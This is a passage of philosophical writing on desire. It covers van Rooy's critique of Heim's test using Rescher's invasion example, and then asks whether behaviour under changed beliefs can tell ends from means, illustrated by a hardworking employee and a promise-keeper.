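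Van Rooy uses an example from Nicholas Rescher to argue that Heim's test is too strict. A German general must attack France either through Belgium or directly across the border. If the French are guarding only the border, going through Belgium means an easy victory. If they are guarding both, the direct route is slightly better because it simplifies transport. The general should surely want to go through Belgium, but Heim's test implies otherwise because the direct route is better in the second case. Van Rooy suggests using Jeffrey's averages instead, so that a person desires something if it is more desirable than their prospects overall. By that standard, with the figures used earlier, the worker desires hard work.

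All these theories evaluate an action relative to the person's current beliefs. A defender of the functional conception can distinguish ends from means by asking what the person would do with different beliefs. If the worker learned about the two-week course or the seniority rule, the worker would no longer tend to work hard, but would still tend to do whatever seemed likely to bring promotion. An enthusiast would keep working hard either way.

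The same method excludes fatigue, since the worker would do nothing to restore it if it went away. The functional conception therefore keeps the gap between what people pursue and what they desire for its own sake, but treats it as a difference in how their behaviour would change rather than a difference between two inner states. The colleague happened to see one such change when promotions were frozen.

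Outside a simulation, observers can rarely change just one of an agent's beliefs. News of the freeze might also make the worker resent the firm. An enthusiast who resented the firm might stop enjoying the work and go home at five too, and the colleague would wrongly attribute this to disappointed ambition.

Behaviour under changed beliefs also can't fully identify desire in the narrow sense. Someone who works late only because they promised to, and who would keep the promise whatever the consequences, will carry on through the freeze, the short course and the seniority rule just as the enthusiast does, even if the work doesn't appeal to them at all. One could tell the two apart by releasing this person from the promise, or by cancelling the project and seeing whether they were disappointed or relieved.
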